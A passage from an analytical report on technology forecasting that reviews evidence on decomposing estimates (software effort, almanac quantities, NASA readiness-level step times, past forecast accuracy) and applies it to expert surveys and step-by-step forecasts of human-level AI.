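The two errors are also unlikely to be spread evenly across a network. People can describe the next step in detail but usually have only a vague idea of the last one, so the segmentation effect will tend to lengthen the early part of the forecast while omissions shorten the later part. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out, so adding steps until a forecast "feels long enough" is not a sound correction.

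### Parts against wholes in software projects

In *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort* (2004), Jørgensen compared estimating a software project as a whole with adding up estimates for its activities. Seven teams of professionals at the Norwegian branch of a large IT consultancy estimated two real projects that had taken 1,340 and 766 hours of work. Each team estimated one as a whole and the other in parts.

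| Project | Average error, whole | Average error, parts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,340 hours | 45% | 23% |
| 766 hours | 55% | 31% |

These figures favour decomposition, but the comparison was not quite fair. The teams had about 90 minutes to estimate in parts and 60 to estimate the whole, and most participants were used to working in parts. With only three or four estimates in each cell, Jørgensen did not test for statistical significance.

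When estimating the whole project, two teams remembered similar projects and how much work those had taken, and both were within 12% of the true figure. The other five, which had no close precedent, had an average error of 67%. Probably the best argument for decomposition in TSA is that a forecaster of a new technology rarely has a close precedent for the whole, but may have one for a particular step, such as building a pilot plant.

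The teams' estimates did not show a segmentation effect. For the larger project, the estimates by parts averaged 1,406 hours and the estimates of the whole averaged 1,413. For the smaller one, the estimates by parts averaged 999 hours, while the four estimates of the whole averaged 1,191 (Jørgensen prints 1,091, apparently an arithmetic error). The teams did not show a planning fallacy either, as 10 of the 14 estimates were too high. The estimates may have been high because the teams were estimating other people's work and both projects were smaller than the company's usual ones.

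Other software studies have had conflicting results. According to Jørgensen, Moløkken found that professionals who estimated in parts were more over-optimistic than those who estimated the whole. In *Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks* (1997), Connolly and Dean ran two experiments in which advanced programming students estimated their own working times for entire projects and for the subtasks. Splitting the estimate improved accuracy in one experiment but not in the other.

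The studies agree much more closely about overconfidence. In Connolly and Dean's experiments, almost half of the actual times fell in the outer 1% tails of the students' distributions, which should have contained only about 2% of them. Neither splitting the task nor training helped, but a procedure that encouraged the students to set generous upper and lower limits did. In Jørgensen's study, the teams were on average 86% confident that the true figure lay between their minimum and maximum, but it did so only 43% of the time, whichever method they used.

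This is a serious problem for TSA, especially if the forecaster also treats the steps as independent, because that narrows the range further. Asking experts for wider limits on each step will therefore probably improve a forecast more than dividing the steps again.

### When decomposition reduces error

In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) tried to identify when splitting works. They recruited 280 people through a university newspaper and asked them to estimate quantities taken from almanacs, such as the number of men's trousers made in a year. Some people estimated the quantity directly, while others estimated several components, which the researchers multiplied together. The error ratio in the table is the factor by which a typical estimate was too large or too small, so 1 is perfect.

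| Quantity (US unless stated) | Direct estimate | Estimate from parts |
|---|---|---|
| Car accidents per year | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| World wheat harvest in bushels | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Area in square miles | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Bank failures in a year | 10.5 | 19.5 |
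| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin in inches | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Splitting improved the estimates for five of the first six quantities, which are in the millions or billions, but worsened them for three of the four smaller quantities. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the gain for the large quantities as roughly 20-fold, but they got that figure by subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing the ratios gives a median improvement of about fourfold, and only three of the six differences were statistically significant. Their reanalysis of two earlier studies is stronger evidence. For six large and uncertain quantities in one of those studies, splitting reduced the typical error from a factor of 99 to a factor of 3.

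They concluded that splitting helps when the target is both very large and very uncertain, and when the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. It did not help with the question about Argentine immigrants, where the parts were no easier to estimate. A typical participant got one part, the US population, wrong by a factor of about 2, and people disagreed about each part as much as they did about the answer.

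These conditions do not transfer directly to TSA. A step time of 4 or 40 years may be very uncertain, but people don't struggle to imagine it, so splitting loses one of its main benefits. The risk of compounding errors is also smaller, because TSA adds durations along a path. If two estimates are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high, but their sum is only 20% too high. Errors can still compound in forecasts that multiply many step probabilities.

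MacGregor and Armstrong also mention that a forecaster can give different parts of a problem to different experts. Their experiment could not measure this benefit because the same person estimated every component, usually without special knowledge. In TSA, a chemist can estimate how long the electrolyte will take and a production engineer how long the pilot plant will take, so the parts may draw on knowledge that no single person making a holistic estimate would have.

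### From short tasks to inventions

The planning fallacy is probably the least transferable of these findings because it concerns people predicting their own work. In the last of their studies, Buehler and colleagues found that observers overestimated how long other people would take, and most forecasters of inventions are observers. An expert working on one of the steps is more like a student predicting when they will finish their thesis, so a single panel may contain biases in both directions.

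Student projects also differ from inventions in having deadlines. In the study of everyday tasks, the students' actual finishing dates followed their deadlines closely (a correlation of 0.82), although their predictions did not. Nobody can set an effective deadline for a discovery. A student who falls behind can also work through the night, while a chemist who has tried every known material may have to wait for a new idea. For these reasons, forecasters can't infer the right correction for inventions from the factor of 1.6 that would have corrected the thesis estimates.

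Overconfidence and the failure to notice missing steps are more likely to carry over to technology forecasts. Both appeared among professionals as well as students, and neither depends on the estimator doing the work. They may well be worse in forecasts that span decades, because people rarely get feedback on such forecasts and the list of steps is itself partly guesswork. The benefit of unpacking is harder to extrapolate, because somebody preparing for a date already knows every step and only needs reminding, while a forecaster can't be reminded of a step that nobody has thought of.

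Comparing the calculated date with a holistic estimate from people who haven't seen the network is still useful. MacGregor and Lichtenstein found in an earlier experiment that a person with two different estimates of the same quantity usually settles on something in between. That is reasonable if the difference is random error, but if one group thought of a safety certification and the other didn't, the forecaster should add the missing step and recalculate.

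## How long the steps took in completed technologies

Records of past projects show how long steps took, but comparing different technologies requires a set of steps that they all share. NASA's technology readiness levels (TRLs) provide one, with nine levels that range from a scientific principle to a system in use.

| Level | What the developers have done |
|---|---|
| 1 | Observed and reported the basic principles |
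| 2 | Formulated a concept or application |
| 3 | Proved the critical function by analysis and experiment |
| 4 | Tested a component in the laboratory |
| 5 | Tested a component in a relevant environment |
| 6 | Demonstrated a model or prototype in a relevant environment |
| 7 | Demonstrated a prototype in space |
| 8 | Completed the actual system and qualified it for flight |
| 9 | Flown it on successful missions |

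Each move up a level can be treated as a step, which gives every technology the same eight steps in series. In the battery example, a working laboratory cell would be at about level 4 and a running pilot plant at about level 6. These steps leave out the time before level 1, when nobody has yet observed the principle. The numbers give only the order of the levels, so a technology at level 6 isn't necessarily two thirds of the way to level 9.

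### The NASA records

*An Assumptions-Based Framework for TRL-Based Cost and Schedule Models* (El-Khoury and Kenley, 2014) analyses 19 aeronautical technologies, ranging from a de-icing system to grooves cut into runways. Peisen and colleagues collected the durations for a 1999 case study by interviewing NASA staff. Twelve of the technologies have times for all eight steps, and the other seven only up to level 6. The table summarises the durations in years.

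| Step | Technologies | Median | Mean | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 19 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 2 to 3 | 19 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 5 |
| 3 to 4 | 19 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 7.5 |
| 4 to 5 | 19 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 5 to 6 | 19 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 22 |
| 6 to 7 | 12 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 8 |
| 7 to 8 | 12 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 12 |
| 8 to 9 | 12 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 11 |

The times are strongly skewed, with most steps taking about a year or less and a few taking far longer. The longest step was the tiltrotor's move from level 5 to level 6, which took 22 years. The tiltrotor is the technology that lets the V-22 Osprey take off like a helicopter and fly like an aeroplane.

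These records confirm that adding up medians gives a date that is too early. For the 12 technologies that reached level 9, the eight median step times add up to 9.3 years. Only three of the 12 finished that quickly. The median total was 14.4 years, and the totals ranged from 3.4 to 47 years.

### The shape of the distribution

A lognormal curve fits this pattern reasonably well. *An Analysis of TRL-Based Cost and Schedule Models* (Kenley and El-Khoury, 2012) cites work by Dubos, Saleh and Braun, who found that the times between readiness levels were lognormal. In the NASA data, the logarithms of the first two step times have standard deviations of 0.90 and 0.96, close to the 0.86 in the earlier three-step example. The longest times may be more common than a lognormal predicts. A lognormal fitted to all 19 times for the step from level 5 to 6 gives a less than 1% chance of the step taking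 22 years or more, as it did for one aircraft, though a single case is weak evidence of how common such long times are.

With so few cases, El-Khoury and Kenley were reluctant to assume that the times followed a particular distribution. They recommended estimating the median with a bootstrap, which draws 19 values at random from the 19 recorded ones, allowing repeats, and takes their median. Repeating this many times shows how much the median varies. They also considered a simpler method, which takes the 5th and 15th of the 19 ranked values as a 95% confidence interval for the median. For the first step, that interval runs from 0.5 to 2.5 years, so even the median is uncertain by a factor of five.

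One extreme case can also distort conclusions about risk. GAO advised in 1999 that a technology should reach at least level 7 before engineering and manufacturing development begins. El-Khoury and Kenley found support for this in the standard deviation of the remaining time to level 9, which falls from more than 10 years at level 5 to 5.6 years at level 6. But nearly all of that drop comes from the tiltrotor. Without it, the standard deviation falls only from 4.6 to 4.4 years. GAO's advice may still be sound, but these data provide little evidence for or against it.

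### Whether each step needs its own distribution

Kenley and El-Khoury tested whether the levels divide development usefully by comparing single steps with the whole span from level 1 to level 3. Both the first step (p = 0.04) and the second (p = 0.005) were significantly shorter than the span. El-Khoury ran eight similar comparisons on a larger set of 582 Army technologies, and every p-value was below 0.0001.

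This evidence is weaker than it looks. A span can't be shorter than a step inside it, so with enough data this kind of comparison will almost always find a difference. The tests show that individual steps take an appreciable time, but a forecaster needs to know whether the steps differ from one another. The first two NASA steps typically took 1.0 and 0.8 years (geometric means), which is not a significant difference. The Army times were also planned rather than actual. El-Khoury and Kenley read them off low-resolution charts, with errors of up to half a year, and El-Khoury added random noise to imitate the usual gap between planned and actual military schedules.

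Because the samples are so small, a forecaster could reasonably use one distribution for all the early steps and a wider one for the later steps, whose durations El-Khoury and Kenley found more variable.

### Whether early steps predict later ones

El-Khoury and Kenley tested whether step times are independent by correlating their logarithms. Among the four steps from level 1 to level 5, five of the six pairs had correlations above 0.6, and the highest was 0.91. This may be because some technologies are harder than others or have slower contractors.

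The pattern didn't extend to the three steps after level 6, which had little consistent relationship with the first four. El-Khoury and Kenley suggest that this is because a technology often passes at that point from a research laboratory to the people who build the operational system. They mention one correlation among the late steps, 0.63 between the sixth and the eighth, but not the correlation of −0.61 between the first step and the last. With about a dozen technologies and 18 pairs that involve a late step, chance could easily produce either correlation.

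The early correlations may also be too high, because the researchers smoothed the figures when interviewees couldn't remember exact dates. One technology, a graphite-fibre bushing for jet engines, is listed as taking exactly 1.9 years for each of its eight steps, which looks like a total divided by eight. Dividing a total evenly makes a slow technology look slow at every step, which creates correlation that may not have existed.

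If the eight steps had been independent, the standard deviation of the 12 complete totals should have been about 8.7 years, but it was 11.4. Without the tiltrotor, it should have been 5.4 and was 6.4. Assuming independence would therefore have made the forecast range too narrow, by roughly a quarter with the tiltrotor and a sixth without it. A single shared factor for the whole network, as in the earlier simulation, doesn't fit these records very well either. One shared factor for the laboratory steps and a separate, weaker one for the steps after level 6 would fit better.

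### How much the early steps improved forecasts

El-Khoury (2012), in *Analytic framework for TRL-based cost and schedule models*, tested whether the correlations were strong enough to be useful. He developed several methods of predicting how long a technology's remaining steps would take from how long its completed steps had taken. He fitted each method on some of the NASA technologies and tested it on others. He compared the methods with a fixed estimate, which gave every technology the same median or mean time for a given step.

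The best method was a form of autoregression, which predicts each later step from the earlier ones using relationships found in other technologies. It reduced a combined measure of error by 15%, from 13.2 with the fixed median to 11.2. Most of the other methods beat the fixed estimates in the early steps but did worse in the later ones.

A 15% improvement is modest, and El-Khoury and Kenley warn that the method may be overfitted to this sample. They suggest using the simple median until somebody tests the method on more data. The benchmark was also a step-by-step forecast, so the result supports revising a forecast as steps are completed, but it doesn't show whether adding up steps is more accurate than estimating the whole duration directly.

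### The nuclear comparison

Crépin, El-Khoury and Kenley (2012), in *It's All Rocket Science*, compared the NASA pattern with US Department of Energy data on 25 technologies for stabilising nuclear materials left over from weapons production. They concluded that the development times were very similar.

The department had scored its technologies on a different scale, so the researchers had to convert the scores into readiness levels. They tried 33 conversions and chose among them partly by how well the resulting nuclear times matched the NASA times, so the match can hardly count as an independent finding. They compared only the times from level 5 to 7 and from level 6 to 7, and they acknowledge that a high p-value means only that a test failed to find a difference. The comparison doesn't settle whether a forecaster can use step times from another field.

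### The missing failures

El-Khoury and Kenley note a more basic limit of the NASA data, which is that every technology in it reached at least level 6. Projects that ended earlier are missing, so the data can't be used to estimate the chance that a step never succeeds. This is survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions from a sample that leaves out failures.

Studying only completed technologies also makes the steps look faster than they usually are. Suppose ten teams attempt the same step. Six succeed, after 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 6 years, and the other four are still trying after 8 years. A researcher who interviews only the successful teams will record a median of 2.5 years and no failures. The median for all ten is 5 years, and nobody yet knows whether the last four will succeed. Slow projects are also more likely to lose their funding, which removes more long times from the record.

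To avoid this, researchers would have to list projects when they start and follow all of them, counting a step that is unfinished after 8 years as taking "at least 8 years". They would also need to record why projects stopped, because a budget cut is little evidence of whether the technology was possible. Without such records, a forecaster has to estimate the chance of failure another way, usually from expert judgement.

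### How past forecasts turned out

A collection of old forecasts can include failures, because predictions remain in print whether or not they come true. Carie Mullins of the Tauri Group, an American consultancy, assembled a large collection for the US Department of Defense in 2012. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), her team extracted 2,279 technology forecasts from 300 documents. They judged 2,092 specific enough to assess and could check 1,055 against later evidence.

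In a follow-up that reused the statistical tests from the earlier work, Mullins's team counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast span on either side of the predicted date (Mullins, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, 2018). A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 would succeed if the event came between 1997 and 2003. The margin grows with the span, so a 30-year forecast could be off by 9 years and still succeed.

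In the 2012 study, six of the eight forecasting methods did significantly better than a theoretical random guess. Forecasts based on numerical trends did better than those based on opinion, and short-term forecasts did better than long-term ones. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) reported much the same from an earlier stage of the project. In that stage, expert methods produced the most forecasts whose events eventually happened, while quantitative methods were better at predicting when events would happen.

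TSA normally relies on experts for both. If the finding is right, forecasters should use experts mainly to draw the network and judge whether each step is feasible, and take the step times from trends where they can. For the battery, they could plot how many charges the best solid electrolytes have survived each year and extend the line to the number a car needs. A step that depends on a discovery has no such trend to extend.

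That difficulty also weakens the comparison, because forecasters can extrapolate a trend only where somebody has been measuring one, and those may be the easier cases. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, written for the funder that commissioned the 2018 follow-up, argues that retrospective studies in general have a similar problem, because different methods were rarely used on the same questions, which makes it hard to tell what caused any difference in accuracy. It also finds the random-guess baselines in this series unconvincing. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. It apparently comes from a RAND study that Gordon, the originator of TSA, wrote with Olaf Helmer.

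Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, but this doesn't rule out a bias toward optimism. An error in years can be calculated only once the event has happened, so this finding also leaves out failures, in this case predictions whose dates passed without the event happening. Those predictions were all too early or simply wrong.

### From hardware to software

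Aerospace and nuclear projects have delays that software projects mostly avoid. Engineers have to build each prototype, wait for a test facility or an aircraft, and satisfy safety reviewers before anyone can use the result. A programmer can change a program and test it again the same afternoon, and copying it is almost free. Two of the 19 NASA technologies, Direct-To and the Surface Movement Advisor, were software tools for managing air traffic. They reached level 6 in 1.6 and 2.1 years, while the median for all 19 was 5.5 years. But the runway grooves, which weren't software, took only 1.5 years.

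The levels are also harder to apply to software. An aircraft part is tested before it enters service, but developers often release software early and learn about its faults from users' complaints. Thousands of people may be using a program, which would suggest level 9, while its developers are still rewriting its central component.

Forecasts about computing have a better record than most. Albright's *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002) reviewed 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener predicted in 1967 would arrive by the end of the century. Fewer than half arrived in time, but about 80% of the predictions in computing and communications were correct. Fye and colleagues found a similar advantage for forecasts about computers and robotics, which they couldn't explain from their data. Steady improvement in computer chips is a plausible cause. If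 so, the advantage would apply to steps that mainly need more computing power, and much less to steps that need a new idea about what to program.

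## What expert surveys say about AI milestones

No data exist on how long the remaining steps to human-level AI will take, so forecasters often ask AI researchers. AI Impacts, a nonprofit research organisation, has run the longest series of such surveys, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, since 2016. Respondents estimate when AI will reach narrow milestones as well as much broader goals that include them, and the two sets of forecasts are often inconsistent.

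### The AI Impacts surveys

For the first edition, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), researchers contacted 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. The researchers asked them when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, and when it would reach human level overall. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 2,778 researchers answered nearly identical questions in October 2023.

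AI Impacts collected answers for the latest edition of its survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses, about 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

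This kind of sample could be biased in either direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may overrepresent researchers optimistic about the field's potential. The 2024 edition probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the six venues. If those researchers expect faster progress than other researchers do, the two biases would partly offset each other.

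AI Impacts asks about the overall goal in two ways. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when, for every occupation, somebody could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. In both cases, AI Impacts tells respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption.

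The researchers also collect dates in two ways. Half the respondents name the years by which a milestone will have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible (fixed probabilities). The other half receive three dates and give a probability for each (fixed years). A group with consistent beliefs would give much the same forecast either way. The table shows the median answers from 2023, which Adamczewski recovered from the raw data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024).

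| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

Respondents asked to name a year for HLMI typically put the 50% point 20 years away, but those asked to give probabilities put it 40 years away. The same thing happened with narrower goals. About 85% of the first group thought machines would have a 50% chance of being able to replace retail salespeople by 2043 or earlier, but the second group's median probability for 2043 was only 50%.

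To get a single date for each goal, AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averages the probabilities for each year, and finds the year when the average reaches 50%. Averaging the years directly wouldn't give a useful date, because a few respondents gave such large numbers that the mean wait for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years. The fitted curves can't always pass through all three answers. For example, one respondent thought a milestone was 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve made it 99.98% likely. Adamczewski found that these errors hardly affect the average, but they would matter to a forecaster using one expert's distribution for a step.

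### Two versions of the same goal

Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, including coordinating the other tasks, they can also do every occupation. Full automation of labor (FAOL) should therefore arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but respondents have placed it decades later in every edition of the survey.

| Edition | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
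|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The FAOL dates are also less stable. Between the 2022 and 2024 editions, the HLMI date moved 18 years earlier and the FAOL date moved 66 years earlier.

"Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI" (2024) says the reason for the large gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts is unknown. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but this is unlikely to be the main reason. In the averaged 2023 forecasts, HLMI has a 50% chance by 2047, while FAOL has only a 20% chance by 2051. If the instruction explained the whole difference, respondents would have to believe that disruption had at least a 60% chance of holding AI back beyond 2051.

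The questions that came before the one on full automation of labor (FAOL) may matter more. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), respondents first estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last. These questions spell out what full automation requires, which according to support theory should make the forecast later. AI Impacts has not tested this by asking about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) after a similar list of difficult tasks.

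The list may also have made people take the word "all" more seriously. If ten occupations each have an independent 90% chance of being automatable by 2060, there is a 35% chance that all ten will be. Someone who pictures a typical office job will answer 90%, which would be right only if the ten were perfectly correlated.

Another survey suggests that automating the last few tasks would take much of the total time. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent thought that AI could already do 21.5% of the tasks people are paid for, and gave a 50% chance that it could do 90% of them in 25 years and 99% in 50. Getting from 90% to 99% would therefore take as long as getting from about a fifth to 90%. Fifty years from the survey is 2068, later than the 2061 date for *every* task in the 2016 AI Impacts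 survey. The samples differed, but this is still a sign that people answering the HLMI question don't take "every task" literally.

Adamczewski recommends treating the two questions as two wordings of one question and combining the answers. With equal weight on each, and using the median instead of the average, the combined forecast for full automation in the 2023 survey is a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Because 2073 is a compromise between two incompatible answers, it is reasonable as a newspaper headline, but a forecaster with a step model should run the model with each answer separately and show how far apart the results are.

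Most people see only one of the two answers. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported a date for either goal. Six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both, and none gave only the FAOL date. A forecaster who takes a figure from the secondary literature will therefore probably get the HLMI date, which is the earlier of the two.

### From arrival dates to step times

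Even consistent survey dates can't serve directly as step times in a network. Respondents estimate the time from the survey to a milestone, while a step time runs from when work on the step can begin. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that respondents in 2023 expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal in 22 years and to solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 27 years. A forecaster who treated these figures as the times for two steps in series would get a total of 49 years, although respondents expected both achievements within 27.

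Subtracting one date from the other gives a step of 5 years, which is better but still unreliable, because the difference between two medians is not generally the median time between the achievements. The dates also don't show whether respondents thought the first achievement had to come before the second, so the survey provides dated milestones for a network but not the links between them.

Subtracting one date from another also magnifies the effect of wording, because errors that look tolerable in a date 50 years away can be larger than the whole step. A forecaster who dated the start of a step from the fixed-probability answers and its end from the fixed-year answers could find 20 years between them even if both dates were for HLMI. Similarly, the averaged dates would put 69 years between HLMI and FAOL, a step that should take no time.

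The milestones also allow a consistency check, because a goal that needs every step can't have an earlier median than any of its steps. In 2023, the date for HLMI was 24 years away, 3 years earlier than the date for AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem. These dates may be consistent, because machines could outperform mathematicians at every task without solving a problem that mathematicians haven't solved either. A forecaster therefore has to settle whether each milestone is required before drawing the network.

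Experts also disagree widely, which makes their estimates harder to combine. A quarter of the 2023 respondents gave full automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. Suppose one expert thinks each of two steps will take 2 years and another thinks each will take 20. If a simulation picks an expert at random for each step, half the runs will total 22 years, which neither expert expects. If it uses the same expert for the whole run, the total will be 4 or 40 years. The second method is usually better, because a person who expects slow progress on one step tends to expect it on others.

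Surveys could avoid some of these problems by asking for step times directly. The question "Once AI can do X, how much longer will it take to do Y?" is harder than "When will AI do Y?", but its answer is the quantity TSA needs. They could also ask whether Y requires X.

### How recent forecasts turned out

Forecasts of the overall goals can't be scored yet, but many short-range forecasts about AI can. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey of predictions for 2025 recorded in advance. According to the summary of the results in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems for AI systems. It underestimated the growth in AI companies' revenue and overestimated public attention to AI.

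Converting an error in a forecast benchmark score into an error in a step time requires knowing how quickly scores were rising. Suppose forecasters expect AI systems to score 20% on a benchmark by the end of the year, and the systems score 40%. The extra 20 points might represent a few months of progress if scores were rising quickly, or several years if they were rising slowly.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which computer scientists, economists and technologists answer monthly questions about AI. Portfolio reports that the panel's median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do, although the experts expected more progress than the public in 71% of the forecasts. The company heads have better information about unreleased systems, but they have products to sell, so the comparison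 alone doesn't show who is right.

The first milestones to arrive can give a misleading impression of a long-range survey. Suppose experts give each of 32 milestones a 20% chance of arriving within five years, and those probabilities are accurate. Six or seven milestones will arrive in that time, all ahead of their median dates, while the late ones won't be known for decades. A reader who looked only at the milestones achieved so far would wrongly conclude that the experts had been far too pessimistic. A fair test compares the number of milestones that arrived by a given date with the number the probabilities implied. If 15 of the 32 had arrived in those five years, the experts would have been too pessimistic.

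### Overestimated steps and wrong steps

When a milestone arrives much earlier than expected, the experts may have chosen the right step but overestimated how long it would take. Or they may have chosen the wrong step, because AI systems could pass the test without the capability it was supposed to indicate.

Chess is an example of the second. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) describes how Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 for their 1995 textbook. They extended the line and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. But anyone who had put "beats the world champion at chess" into a network as a sign of general reasoning ability would have been badly misled, because the winning machine could do little besides play chess.

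An early benchmark result could justify a much earlier forecast or almost no change, depending on which explanation is right. If the first step was easier than expected and step times are correlated, the forecaster should shorten the estimates for the later steps. If the test was a poor stand-in for the capability, the forecaster should put the missing capability back into the network as an unfinished step and leave the later estimates roughly where they were.

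For a coding benchmark, testing the same systems on new problems that require the same ability in a different form can help tell the explanations apart. Competitive-programming problems come with precise instructions and an automatic check of the answer, while much of a professional programmer's work has neither. If high scores carry over to that work, the step was probably overestimated. The next steps in the network also provide evidence. Completing an overestimated step should allow work on the next one to begin, but if nothing that supposedly depended on the milestone becomes easier, the milestone was probably not the real obstacle.

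### Choosing milestones that can be checked

The Gruetzemacher and Dorner paper is a research agenda for AI forecasting. One of its questions is how to break abstract AI technologies down into targets that are easier to forecast. The researchers used a Delphi process to collect questions and methods from 15 experts, 12 of whom then rated items from 1 to 5. One method, identifying clear and effective forecasting targets, averaged 4.29 for importance and 3.67 for feasibility, though only six or seven people rated it.

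According to the agenda, a good target should be objectively verifiable, likely in the near term, and indicative of some kind of progress that is useful to decision-makers. HLMI fails to meet at least the first two conditions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think that the vagueness of such goals makes forecasts about them less valuable, and that surveys are probably more useful for short- and medium-term questions.

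They also propose a small experiment in decomposition. Forecasters would predict the score on SuperGLUE, a language-understanding benchmark, from forecasts of the size of the largest trained model and the size of the largest cleaned dataset. Within months, this would show whether forecasting the inputs gives a better prediction than forecasting the score directly. The experiment wouldn't show whether a high SuperGLUE score brings human-level AI any closer.

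The more precisely a forecaster defines a test, the easier it is to agree on whether an AI system has passed it, but the easier it also is for a system to pass without the broader ability the test is meant to measure. Using several unrelated tests for each step would reduce that risk. The forecaster could count a step as complete only when systems pass most of its tests, including at least one based on real work.

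Another option is to keep the goal vague and let people judge later whether it has been met. The Forecasting Research Institute did this by describing several scenarios for AI in 2030 and asking its panellists what share of the panel would say that each was closest to reality. The average answer for the "rapid" scenario was 23%. According to a comment thread under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, its report at first presented this figure as an ordinary probability, and the institute restored the original wording after criticism.

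The distinction matters when using the number in a simulation. An expert who is certain that progress won't be rapid, but expects a quarter of the panel to misjudge it, would answer 25%. If everyone on the panel would agree in 2030, the average answer would equal the average probability, but the more they are likely to disagree, the less the average answer reflects the chance of rapid progress. Using 23% as a step's chance of success would treat a forecast of people's opinions as a forecast of the technology.

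## Step-by-step forecasts of human-level AI before 2025

Surveys leave out the links between milestones, but a few forecasters worked out those links themselves before 2025. Enough time has passed to compare their lists of steps with what happened.

### Path-specific forecasting

The simplest version, which needs no network, is what Luke Muehlhauser called path-specific forecasting in a 2016 study of AI timelines for the Open Philanthropy Project. The forecaster lists the abilities that current AI systems lack, imagines the shortest route to human-level AI, and treats the time that route would take as a lower bound on when human-level AI will arrive. For example, somebody might think that human-level AI needs hierarchical planning (breaking a large goal into smaller ones), long-term memory, and a way to combine logical reasoning with statistical learning. If nobody is close to any of these,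 human-level AI might be at least 20 years away. Somebody who thought video games were a good test might note that the most general AI system couldn't yet master the games for the Atari 2600, an early console, and estimate that mastering PlayStation 3 games would take at least another 15 years.

Muehlhauser hadn't seen anyone use much more than their gut to set such bounds. He used the same reasoning when he confidently predicted that human-level AI would not arrive within 10 years. His 70% interval ran from about 10 to 120 years. If the other 30% is split evenly between earlier and later dates, he gave arrival within 10 years about a 15% chance.

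Those ten years ended in 2026, and the prediction was correct. Muehlhauser suggested defining the goal as a machine that could match the median worker in 95% of occupations, with at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the cost. Many of those occupations involve physical work, and no machine meets that standard. But this is only one correct prediction, and anyone who assumed that AI would take a long time would have made it too.

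The example lists were less useful for predicting which steps would come next. By 2020, a DeepMind program had beaten a standard human score on all 57 games in a widely used Atari test set, but the next step was not PlayStation 3 games. Large language models trained on text learned to hold conversations, write programs and pass professional exams without mastering console games first. The same training improved several abilities at once, so developers didn't need a separate breakthrough for each.

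A lower bound of this kind holds only if every item on the list is necessary and the forecaster uses the shortest time each could take. For items that people can work on in parallel, the bound is the longest of those times, not their sum. The forecaster can also miss a shorter route.

Muehlhauser noticed another problem when he discussed timelines with other people. Even when he seemed to change someone's mind about one part of their reasoning, their overall estimate rarely changed, as it would have in an explicit calculation. He suspected that their estimates had never really been based on those parts, and that the same might be true of his own forecasts.

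### Sandberg's simulation of brain emulation

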